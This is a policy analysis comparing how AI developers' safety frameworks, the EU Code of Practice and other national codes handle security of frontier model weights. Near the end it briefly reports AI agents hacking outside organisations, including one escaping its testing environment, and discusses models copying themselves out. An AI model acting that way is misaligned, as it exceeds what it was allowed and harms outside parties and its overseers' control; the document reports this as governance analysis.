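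Like incidents that don't reach the weights, a period with no reported theft is weak evidence about weight security. Suppose a developer with strong security has a 1% chance each year of having its weights stolen, one with weak security has a 10% chance, and the public learns of half of all thefts. The strong developer then has a 99.5% chance of a year with no publicly known theft, and the weak one has a 95% chance. Someone who initially put the chance of strong security at 50% should raise it to only about 51% after one such year and about 53% after three.

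A test aimed at the weights, such as the simulated insider attacks that RAND lists under SL3, would be much more informative. A company could publish who ran the test, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights, without describing its defences.

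## How have companies turned the Seoul pledge into security levels?

The Seoul Commitments set no security levels, but each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. Most companies that published one promise stronger protection for the weights of more dangerous models. Of the 12 frameworks in METR's December 2025 count, 11 covered weight security. But the companies do not share a scale. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's levels, while the Emirati company G42 uses its own. OpenAI lists security practices without naming the attackers they should stop. Anthropic recommends a RAND level for the industry but does not promise to reach it unilaterally.

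### From a threshold to a security level

A typical framework produces a graded duty in four steps:

1. The company describes a dangerous capability and sets a threshold, such as significant help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. If so, a stricter set of security measures applies to the model's weights.
4. If the company cannot put those measures in place, it delays or stops work on the model. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks.

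Anthropic went through the first three steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. At the time, its policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included measuring how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied ASL-3, which its previous model had not required. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

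Anthropic treated doubt as sufficient reason to apply the stricter level. Google DeepMind handles doubt by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below the actual thresholds. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses the model more closely and draws up a response plan, but if it decides the danger is still distant, the plan may be only to move the alert threshold.

The timing of the tests matters too, because a thief can steal the weights before a model is released. Google DeepMind requires its full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company, and applies security measures earlier "where appropriate". OpenAI requires security controls during development for its second-highest class of models.

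### Seven frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. For the other five companies, the table uses the passages that METR quoted or summarised in December 2025. A dash means those passages do not cover the point.

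| Company | Main thresholds | Required security | RAND level named | Attackers | Insiders and physical sites | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research | ASL-3 protections or better; extra security projects for automated research | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state attacks; it excludes sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Insider programme and site sweeps in its 2024 plans | The company; outside review in some cases |
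| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation; automated AI research | "Level 2+" for misuse; levels 3 and 4 for automated research | Yes | Level 2+ covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Insider risk teams and background checks; stronger data centre security at level 4 | The company; outsiders as needed |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability | Six kinds of security practice for High | No | None named | Access management | Auditing is one of the six practices |
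| Microsoft | "High" and "Critical" risk | Layered defences and encrypted weights for High | No | High covers most cybercrime groups and insiders | Limited access; physical limits on data transfer likely for Critical | Simulated attacks, by outsiders "where appropriate" |
| Meta | "Moderate", "High" and "Critical" risk | Access for a core team at High, and for a few experts at Critical | No | Hackers, without further detail | Limited access | — |
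| G42 (UAE) | Biological and cyber capabilities | Its own levels 1 to 4 | No | State-sponsored groups from level 2 | — | — |
| Naver (South Korea) | No capability threshold | None for weights | No | — | — | — |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. G42's level 2 is much more demanding than RAND's SL2. It should make theft "highly unlikely" even by organised crime or a state-sponsored group, whereas SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic attempts by professionals. G42's top two levels are hard to tell apart, because both should resist concerted attempts with state support.

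Companies can also make similar promises under different labels. Microsoft aims to protect its High models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, roughly the attackers in RAND's definition of SL3. Google DeepMind's level 2+ is meant to stop similar attackers, but it starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The company reserves measures against "unilateral access" for level 3, so level 2+ is meant to protect against insiders but may not include the control that would stop one of them from reaching the weights alone. Google DeepMind also adopts only RAND's goals, not its lists of measures, so an inspector could not use those lists to check the company's claim.

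Some commitments are looser. At its highest level, Meta promises protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could cite cost as a reason to do less. xAI has a single security standard for all models, regardless of capability, which should stop "a motivated non-state actor". Its biological threshold, which requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, measures how often the model refuses, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals.

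The frameworks contain little detail on physical security. The most detailed account is in a list of planned ASL-3 measures on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to search its premises regularly for intruders and hidden surveillance devices, and to test its physical defences with simulated break-ins. It also planned to require more than one person to authorise access to weights, and to plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic published the list in October 2024 and called it non-binding.

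METR found some form of accountability in all 12 frameworks, but overseeing a company's process is different from inspecting its defences. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, so a model that crosses only a biological threshold does not trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but that check does not cover "substantive outcomes".

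Google DeepMind promises less. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticised the new governance section of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also does not specify when outside experts would take part or what information they would receive.

### Signatories without a security promise

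According to METR's December 2025 count, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, names six that had no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in June 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu had not published a framework.

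Nine of the 20 signatories, counting Naver and all three Chinese companies, had no framework with a commitment to secure model weights. The Seoul procedure was supposed to turn a general pledge into specific duties, but for these nine it has produced nothing that outsiders can compare.

### One biological capability in three frameworks

Two hypothetical models illustrate how far the frameworks agree. Model A can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Model B can also replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team designing a new biological weapon.

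| Company | Security for Model A | Security for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections or better | At least as strong as ASL-3; roughly RAND SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry |
| Google DeepMind | Level 2+ | Level 2+, because it has no higher CBRN threshold |
| OpenAI | Six kinds of practice for High capability | Further safeguards for Critical capability, with details to follow |

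Model A would get broadly similar protection at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since both aim to stop well-organised criminals. They differ mainly on insiders, whom Google DeepMind counts among the threats without qualification, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's promise is hard to compare with either because its six practices, which include access management and supply chain security, could describe a system that stops a foreign intelligence service or one that stops only amateurs.

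Even Model A might cross the threshold at one company and not at another, because companies measure "help" against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with publicly available research and tools. Amazon's baseline therefore changes as new tools become public. If a competitor released an equally capable model to the public, Amazon could conclude that its own model no longer provided extra help, and the stricter security would not apply. Google DeepMind's baseline is fixed, but the company may also lower its recommended security level when comparable public models have weaker protection.

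For Model B, none of the three companies promises SL4 on its own. A new pathogen could be worse than any known one, so the danger rises, but the promised security level stops rising with it.

Google DeepMind stops at level 2+ because it thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. It expects them to have low to medium resources and to be less capable than the cybercrime syndicates in RAND's third class of attacker. A serious weakness in this reasoning is that the thief need not be the user. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and an amateur who could never have broken into Google could then get a copy.

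### Promises raised, narrowed and made conditional

Companies have both raised and lowered their security promises since the start of 2025. Google DeepMind has mostly raised its own. In February 2025 it announced recommended security levels for its capability thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). It first recommended level 2 for dangerous misuse, then raised this to level 2+ in April 2026. The GovAI reviewer welcomed the change, particularly because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

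In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and said that such models would need more than ASL-3. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders under a state's influence, whatever their sophistication. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the standard no longer required protection against an employee whom a foreign agency had bribed or blackmailed. The company activated ASL-3 the same month. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections, so the exclusion presumably still applies.

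The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it lists SL4 only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally.

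Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one would lose its influence and ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Another difficulty was measuring whether a model had reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3 therefore calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than a fixed list of measures for each level. This is more flexible, but Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of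 what counts as a good argument.

Anthropic still makes some firm promises. If a risk report describes a security measure, the company will either keep to it or report the change. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic now puts its more ambitious security plans, such as research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, in a public roadmap of goals that it says are "not hard commitments". The company grades its own progress. For example, one goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was about finding ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote the goal, chose the test, and declared the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

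### Whether it makes sense to wait for competitors

Google DeepMind makes a similar argument to Anthropic's. It believes its recommended security levels will have "limited social utility" unless the entire field adopts them, and it says the field must act as a whole on level 4 in particular.

To see how much one company can achieve alone, suppose that three developers have equally dangerous models, and that each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year.

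| Who improves security | Chance of theft at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10%, 10%, 10% | 27% |
| One developer | 1%, 10%, 10% | 20% |
| All three | 1%, 1%, 1% | 3% |

A company that acts alone removes about a quarter of the total risk, which is much less than joint action achieves but still useful. The benefit would shrink if thieves who failed at one company moved on to the next. It would grow if the company acting alone had the most capable model, because thieves could not steal an equally capable one elsewhere. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead covers this second case, but only for models that can automate AI research, not for a leading model that crosses only a biological threshold.

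Conditional promises can also lead every company to wait for the others. Google DeepMind may judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models elsewhere. If two developers followed that rule, both would comply if their security were equal, however weak.

Anthropic's new approach is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop when a model's risks exceed the company's thresholds. Anthropic may now go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if this argument plays a major role. A threshold that depends on competitors' behaviour gives the public much less assurance than a fixed one, although Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds.

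A company can still choose to stop when it has no duty to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is evidence that the company will make some sacrifice for security. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when it has done enough, and its competitors have no obligation to delay their own models.

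Anthropic argues that voluntary frameworks are not the best way to apply its recommendations. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Where governments regulate, it wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence. Anthropic would not require developers to guard their weights against others already bound by a credible safety regime, so the level of security could depend on who takes part.

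## Does the EU Code of Practice set a security level?

The EU Code of Practice does not set a security level. Each company that signs it chooses which attackers its security should stop, adopts a long list of measures or equivalents, and explains its choices to a regulator. An earlier draft referred to RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), but the final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance.

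### A voluntary text tied to a legal duty

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (Samwald, Ziosi and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet this duty.

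Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the EU Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. Under the EU Code's own terms, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

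The EU Code also affects companies that refuse to sign it, because it informs how the Commission judges the alternatives they offer, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

The security chapter applies to few companies. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 calculations, and the experts who led the drafting assumed this would cover 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on frontier models.

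### How Commitment 6 works

Commitment 6 is the promise on security, but it depends on several other parts of the chapter. Together they require a signatory to do five things:

1. Define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and describe the security needed at each.
2. Set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security is meant to stop.
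3. Put in place the measures listed in Appendix 4, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.
4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and proceed only if it is.
5. Report the goal, the measures and the reasoning to the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

This is structured like a graded standard, but each company defines its own tiers, so two signatories with equally dangerous models could protect them to different levels.

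Under Measure 6.1, the Security Goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The first two groups resemble the attackers in RAND's definition of SL3, but naming them does not set a security level, because non-state threats range from amateur hackers to large criminal gangs. Foreign governments are included only if the company expects them to attack. A leading developer would struggle to deny that it expects such attacks, but it could still choose how capable a state attacker to plan for.

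The Code similarly leaves open how to treat insiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The AI Office would judge whether a goal with that exclusion is adequate, and the answer should depend on how dangerous the model is.

The Code is more exact about how long protection lasts. It covers the model's whole lifecycle, until the company makes the weights "publicly available for download" or securely deletes them. This includes a hosted model whose weights remain private and a retired model on an old backup drive. The Seoul Commitments left the status of hosted models unclear by using the word "unreleased". Companies may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

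Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. However, a company that compared only general ability might claim the exemption for a model that is weaker than a free one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, even though theft of this model would add to the danger. A stricter reading would require the model to be inferior in every relevant respect, which fits the EU Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of systemic risk.

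### What signatories must do about people and buildings

Appendix 4 pairs each objective with a method. For example, a company accounts for every copy of the weights by keeping a secure register of all devices and locations that store them. A company may use a different method, but it must still achieve the objective and justify the change to the AI Office.

The company checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors before they get, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. It authorises each person and program that needs access, and reviews those permissions at least every six months. It also limits how many people can access the weights without going through copy-resistant software. Devices that store weights must raise an alert when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage.

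The Code of Practice also establishes that an AI system can be an insider, which the earlier pledges left open. Appendix 4.4 covers theft or sabotage "carried out by models". Companies must isolate models in sandboxes (restricted software environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. They must also check training data for signs of tampering.

Under the Code, companies restrict physical access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to "required personnel only" and regularly inspect them for unauthorised people and devices. The stated objective is to protect systems that host weights, so these measures might not cover a conference room like the one at OpenAI where staff found a recorder.

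| Subject | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Left open | Left open | The company must name them |
| Access to weights | "Limited access" | Nothing specific | Authorised people and programs only, reviewed at least every six months |
| Staff screening | Nothing | Nothing | Background checks, including contractors |
| Insider threats | A "robust" detection programme | Investment in safeguards | Training, copying alerts and integrity tests |
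| Buildings | "Robust" physical security | Nothing | Required staff only, with regular inspections |
| Copies of weights | No register | No register | Register of every device and location |
| AI models as insiders | Nothing | Nothing | Sandboxes and checks for tampering |

The added precision makes violations easier to identify. Under the EU Code, Developer A, the hypothetical company with 500 staff able to read the weights, would have to check the backgrounds of all 500, justify their access, and inspect its sites. If it did none of this and had no equivalent measures, it would clearly be in breach. Developer B, with 15 such staff, would have less to do but would still need a register of copies and a way to detect intrusions.

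Some of the Code's terms remain vague. Inspections must be "regular", simulated attacks "frequent" and tests of employees' integrity "periodic", but the Code sets no specific frequency for any of them. Companies need to use confidential computing only "as appropriate". The Code also does not cap the number of people with access.

The rules on assurance have a larger gap. Companies must test their defences, monitor networks and devices for intrusions, and have a security team that responds. But they need independent external reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes that judgment first. A developer with a large security department could therefore rely mainly on its own staff to check their work.

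### What happened to SL3

METR used the third draft of the EU Code as the main source for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample company policy. The sample commits the company to security that meets "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher levels for more dangerous models. For a model that could largely automate AI research, it calls for SL4 or better, but states that nobody has yet developed the necessary measures.

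The rewritten sample, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws on the final text. The summary in the August 2025 version no longer sets SL3 as a general minimum. SL3 still appears in an example tier for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks, but METR notes that the tiers and their safeguards are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice", so a company that copies this wording into its framework is adopting SL3 by choice.

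Neither Commitment 6 nor Appendix 4 of the final EU Code names SL3 or any other RAND level. The Code mentions RAND in Measure 7.3, which covers what companies report to the AI Office. Signatories must describe how their measures meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company could compare itself with a different standard, or report that it meets RAND's recommendations only in part, without breaching this clause.

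The list of measures also does not match SL3. It omits approval by more than one person, which RAND recommends at SL3, so a company could follow the whole appendix and still fall short of that level. Yet it includes staff integrity tests, which RAND first recommends at SL4.

If the Code had kept the SL3 minimum, the AI Office could have failed a company whose defences clearly would not stop a criminal gang. Under the final text, it must instead judge whether the company chose a suitable security goal, met it, and left only an acceptable risk. The lead drafters' closing statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but does not explain the change.

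### Who has signed

The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It started with 26, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and had 28 in April 2026. By September, eight of those 28 were gone and one new name had been added. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the shorter list probably makes little difference to weight security.

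xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to the rest, calling the other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach, as reported in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed everything but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

Meta declined to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the EU Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer has signed. Counting xAI, nine of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul Commitments have accepted the security chapter.

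Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing is less voluntary than it was at Seoul, because a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the same regulator.

Signing may also give the AI Office information that the public cannot see. Mistral, which had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, must give the office an unredacted one if it provides a model with systemic risk. The public gets only a summary, and only where necessary.

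### What the AI Office can now enforce

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

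The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to buy security that mainly protects others. In an earlier example, measures costing $100 million a year saved a developer only $30 million in expected losses. Suppose the developer has a turnover of $10 billion, so the maximum fine is $300 million, and it has a 25% chance each year of receiving that fine if it goes without the measures. The fine adds $75 million to the expected cost of weak security, bringing it to $105 million, so the measures are worth buying. If the chance is 5%, the fine adds only $15 million, and the developer still saves money by not buying them. The strength of the incentive therefore depends heavily on whether the AI Office can detect weak security.

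On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor AI can steal the model. She did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

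In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In one case, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such escapes. The EU Code asks for sandboxes, but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out, whereas these agents attacked other organisations.

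Staffing may limit enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. The lead drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement.

### Too detailed, or too weak?

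The companies' public objections to the EU Code are mostly about copyright, innovation and legal uncertainty, not weight security. xAI accepted the security chapter while rejecting the others. Some of Appendix 4's technical requirements could become outdated, such as 256-bit encryption with keys on a particular kind of chip. The drafters addressed this by letting companies use alternatives that work as well and by asking the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

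The argument that the EU Code is too weak is more persuasive. Without a minimum level, a company can set a modest Security Goal, meet it in full, and report success. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes this criticism more broadly, arguing that providers still partly define key terms in the rules the AI Office is enforcing, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Applied to security, the taxonomy could show whether each company plans for criminals, bribed employees or foreign intelligence services.

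As written, the EU Code requires a company's security to keep systemic risk acceptable as well as meet the company's own goal, so a weak goal for a dangerous model should fail. This assumes that the AI Office will reject a company's account of acceptable risk when that account is poor. A single floor of SL3 would have its own drawbacks, since it might be more than some covered models need and too little for the most dangerous ones.

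The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty without amending the EU Code. The drafters asked it to publish ongoing guidance on compliance, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the EU Code consistently. It could use either to explain which attackers it expects a Security Goal to cover for a given kind of model. This would restore some of what the SL3 floor provided, although a company could still argue for a different goal.

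## Are the jurisdictions converging on a common graded standard?

The jurisdictions are not yet converging on a common graded standard. They increasingly use the same words about weight security, but they have not agreed on which attackers a developer must withstand or which models need the most protection. A European technical standard from late 2025 has the best mechanism for spreading one rule across countries, but its only sentence on weights does not set a security level.

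### Four tests of convergence

Two texts converge on a graded standard to the extent that they give the same answers to four questions:

1. Which asset must the developer protect?
2. Which attackers must the protection stop?
3. At which model capabilities must the protection become stronger?
4. What proof must the developer give, and to whom?

Agreeing only that developers must guard their model weights means little, because one government could have amateur hackers in mind and another foreign intelligence services. An agreement that covered everything except how developers prove compliance would also be fragile, because one regulator might accept a company's word that it had reached a security level while another insisted on an inspection.

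### The Canadian, British and Chinese texts

Canada issued a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 published the Hiroshima Code. Canada's industry department lists 46 signatories, including Cohere and IBM (ISED, 2023). The code's only specific security measure is to assess cyber-security risk and take "proportionate measures", including against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. It does not mention weights, insiders or physical security. Canada went further than the G7 or the Seoul signatories on outside checks. Under the code, developers of systems open to the public should arrange third-party audits before release, but it does not specify whether the auditors should look at security.

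The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that where model weights "could be confidential", developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the verb is stronger than the G7's. The condition is strange from a safety point of view because the duty depends on whether the weights are secret rather than on what the model can do, so the same provision covers a bank's fraud detector and a model that could help design a pathogen.

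Other parts of the UK code would make theft harder. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets and give people only the access they need in the environments where they build models. But the code contains nothing on insider threats or physical security, even though the same government recommended staff screening and site protection in October 2023. This is probably because the 2023 paper was for a few frontier developers, while the 2025 code is for almost any organisation that builds or runs an AI system.

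The government also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect. The guide suggests that a company offering its own large language model could keep the weights in isolated storage, restrict access by role, and set alerts for unusual access, though organisations may choose other solutions. It also explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for high-risk systems, to once a year, for low-risk ones. This rule grades only how often an organisation acts, and the organisation judges its own risk.

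ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the UK code into a European standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) repeats the code's sentence on weights word for word and also omits insiders and physical security.

In China, 17 companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides an English translation. The companies promise to encrypt operational data, control access to business secrets, and test their infrastructure with simulated attacks. The commitments do not mention weights, insiders or physical security. Weights are arguably a business secret, so a generous reading would include them. But the same sentence covers users' privacy and uploaded files, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about customers' data.

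All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) also signed the Chinese commitments. Of the two, only the Seoul Commitments contain an explicit promise to invest in protecting model weights.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded from similar and sometimes identical language that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. He also found that the Chinese companies went into more detail on securing data and infrastructure. They left out Seoul's central idea, the red lines that a model must not cross without adequate safeguards. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to boost the economy with AI.

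The revised version of July 2025, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (CnAISDA, 2025), comes from China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It adds promises on international cooperation and on misuse in high-risk fields, but still does not mention model weights. The English title now includes "security" as well as "safety", but the Chinese title uses the same word as before, *anquan*, which means both.

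### The texts compared

| Text | Are weights protected? | Attackers named | What calls for stronger protection | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code (2023) | Yes | Insiders | Each organisation's view of the risk | None required; voluntary questionnaire |
| Seoul Commitments (2024) | Yes, if unreleased | Insiders | Thresholds that each company sets | Published framework, minus sensitive details |
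| EU Code (2025) | Yes, until published or deleted | Chosen by the company, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders | Risk tiers that each company defines | Report to a regulator, which can demand documents |
| Canadian code (2023) | Not mentioned | None | Risk, with no scale | Third-party audits before public release, not specific to security |
| UK code (2025) | Yes, if confidential | None, only kinds of attack | "Proportionate" protection, with no scale | Security testing; independent testers recommended |
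| ETSI standard (2025) | Yes, if confidential | None, only kinds of attack | "Proportionate" protection, with no scale | As in the UK code, plus a separate specification for assessing conformity |
| Chinese commitments (2024) | Not mentioned | None | Baselines that each company sets | Disclosure of safety measures |

The texts come closest to agreeing on what to protect. Five of the seven mention model weights, although the British and European texts use the same sentence and so hardly count as separate examples. Three texts mention insiders, and only the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code mention physical security.

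None of the jurisdictions sets a capability level at which every developer must strengthen its weight security. The EU Code applies only to models above a legal risk threshold, which determines which companies have duties but not how strong their defences must be. The evidence developers give of their security also varies widely, from answers to a voluntary questionnaire to a report that a regulator can challenge.

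A developer whose defences would stop a lone hacker or a careless employee, but not a criminal gang, could plausibly claim to follow all seven texts. Only the EU Code would require it to explain such a modest security goal to a regulator that could object.

### Shared words without shared levels

The table shows shared vocabulary but not shared levels. Much of the vocabulary was copied. Phrases from the White House commitments of 2023 reappear in both the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments. The G7 may also have borrowed from the Canadian code, which was published before the Hiroshima Code and shares 19 consecutive words with it about training staff in "their duties and the organization's risk management practices". The wording has also reached American state law through California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights.

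Jurisdictions can agree particularly easily on words such as "proportionate", "appropriate" and "adequate". These words express the principle behind a graded standard, that protection should match risk, but give no scale for measuring either. A Canadian official and a British one could agree that security should be proportionate and still disagree about whether a particular model needs a locked room or an armed guard.

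Different words can also conceal agreement. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a summary of the EU Code, refers to "unreleased model parameters" where the Seoul signatories wrote "weights". For most purposes the two terms mean the same thing.

The four national and technical texts all mention the danger of data poisoning, which neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments does. The four texts do converge here, but on a different problem from weight theft, since a poisoned model may behave badly for its owner's customers, while a stolen model still works for the thief.

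### How the texts could move closer together

The easiest method is to map the texts onto one another so that companies can see where their duties overlap. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the EU Code with what leading AI companies had already promised or were doing. It appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code replaced that draft, so such maps need frequent updating.

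Mapping also shows that meeting one text's requirement often satisfies another's, but not vice versa. A company that authorises each person's access to weights and reviews it every six months, as the EU Code requires, can also claim the "limited access" of the Hiroshima Code, but limited access alone doesn't meet the EU Code. Only the governments and companies behind the texts can close such gaps.

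Organisations in many countries already describe their practices in the OECD's questionnaire, but it has no question about what level of attacker their security should stop. If the OECD added that question, with RAND's five classes of attacker as possible answers, companies would start reporting on a common scale before any government had adopted one. Their answers would be comparable, although nobody would have verified them.

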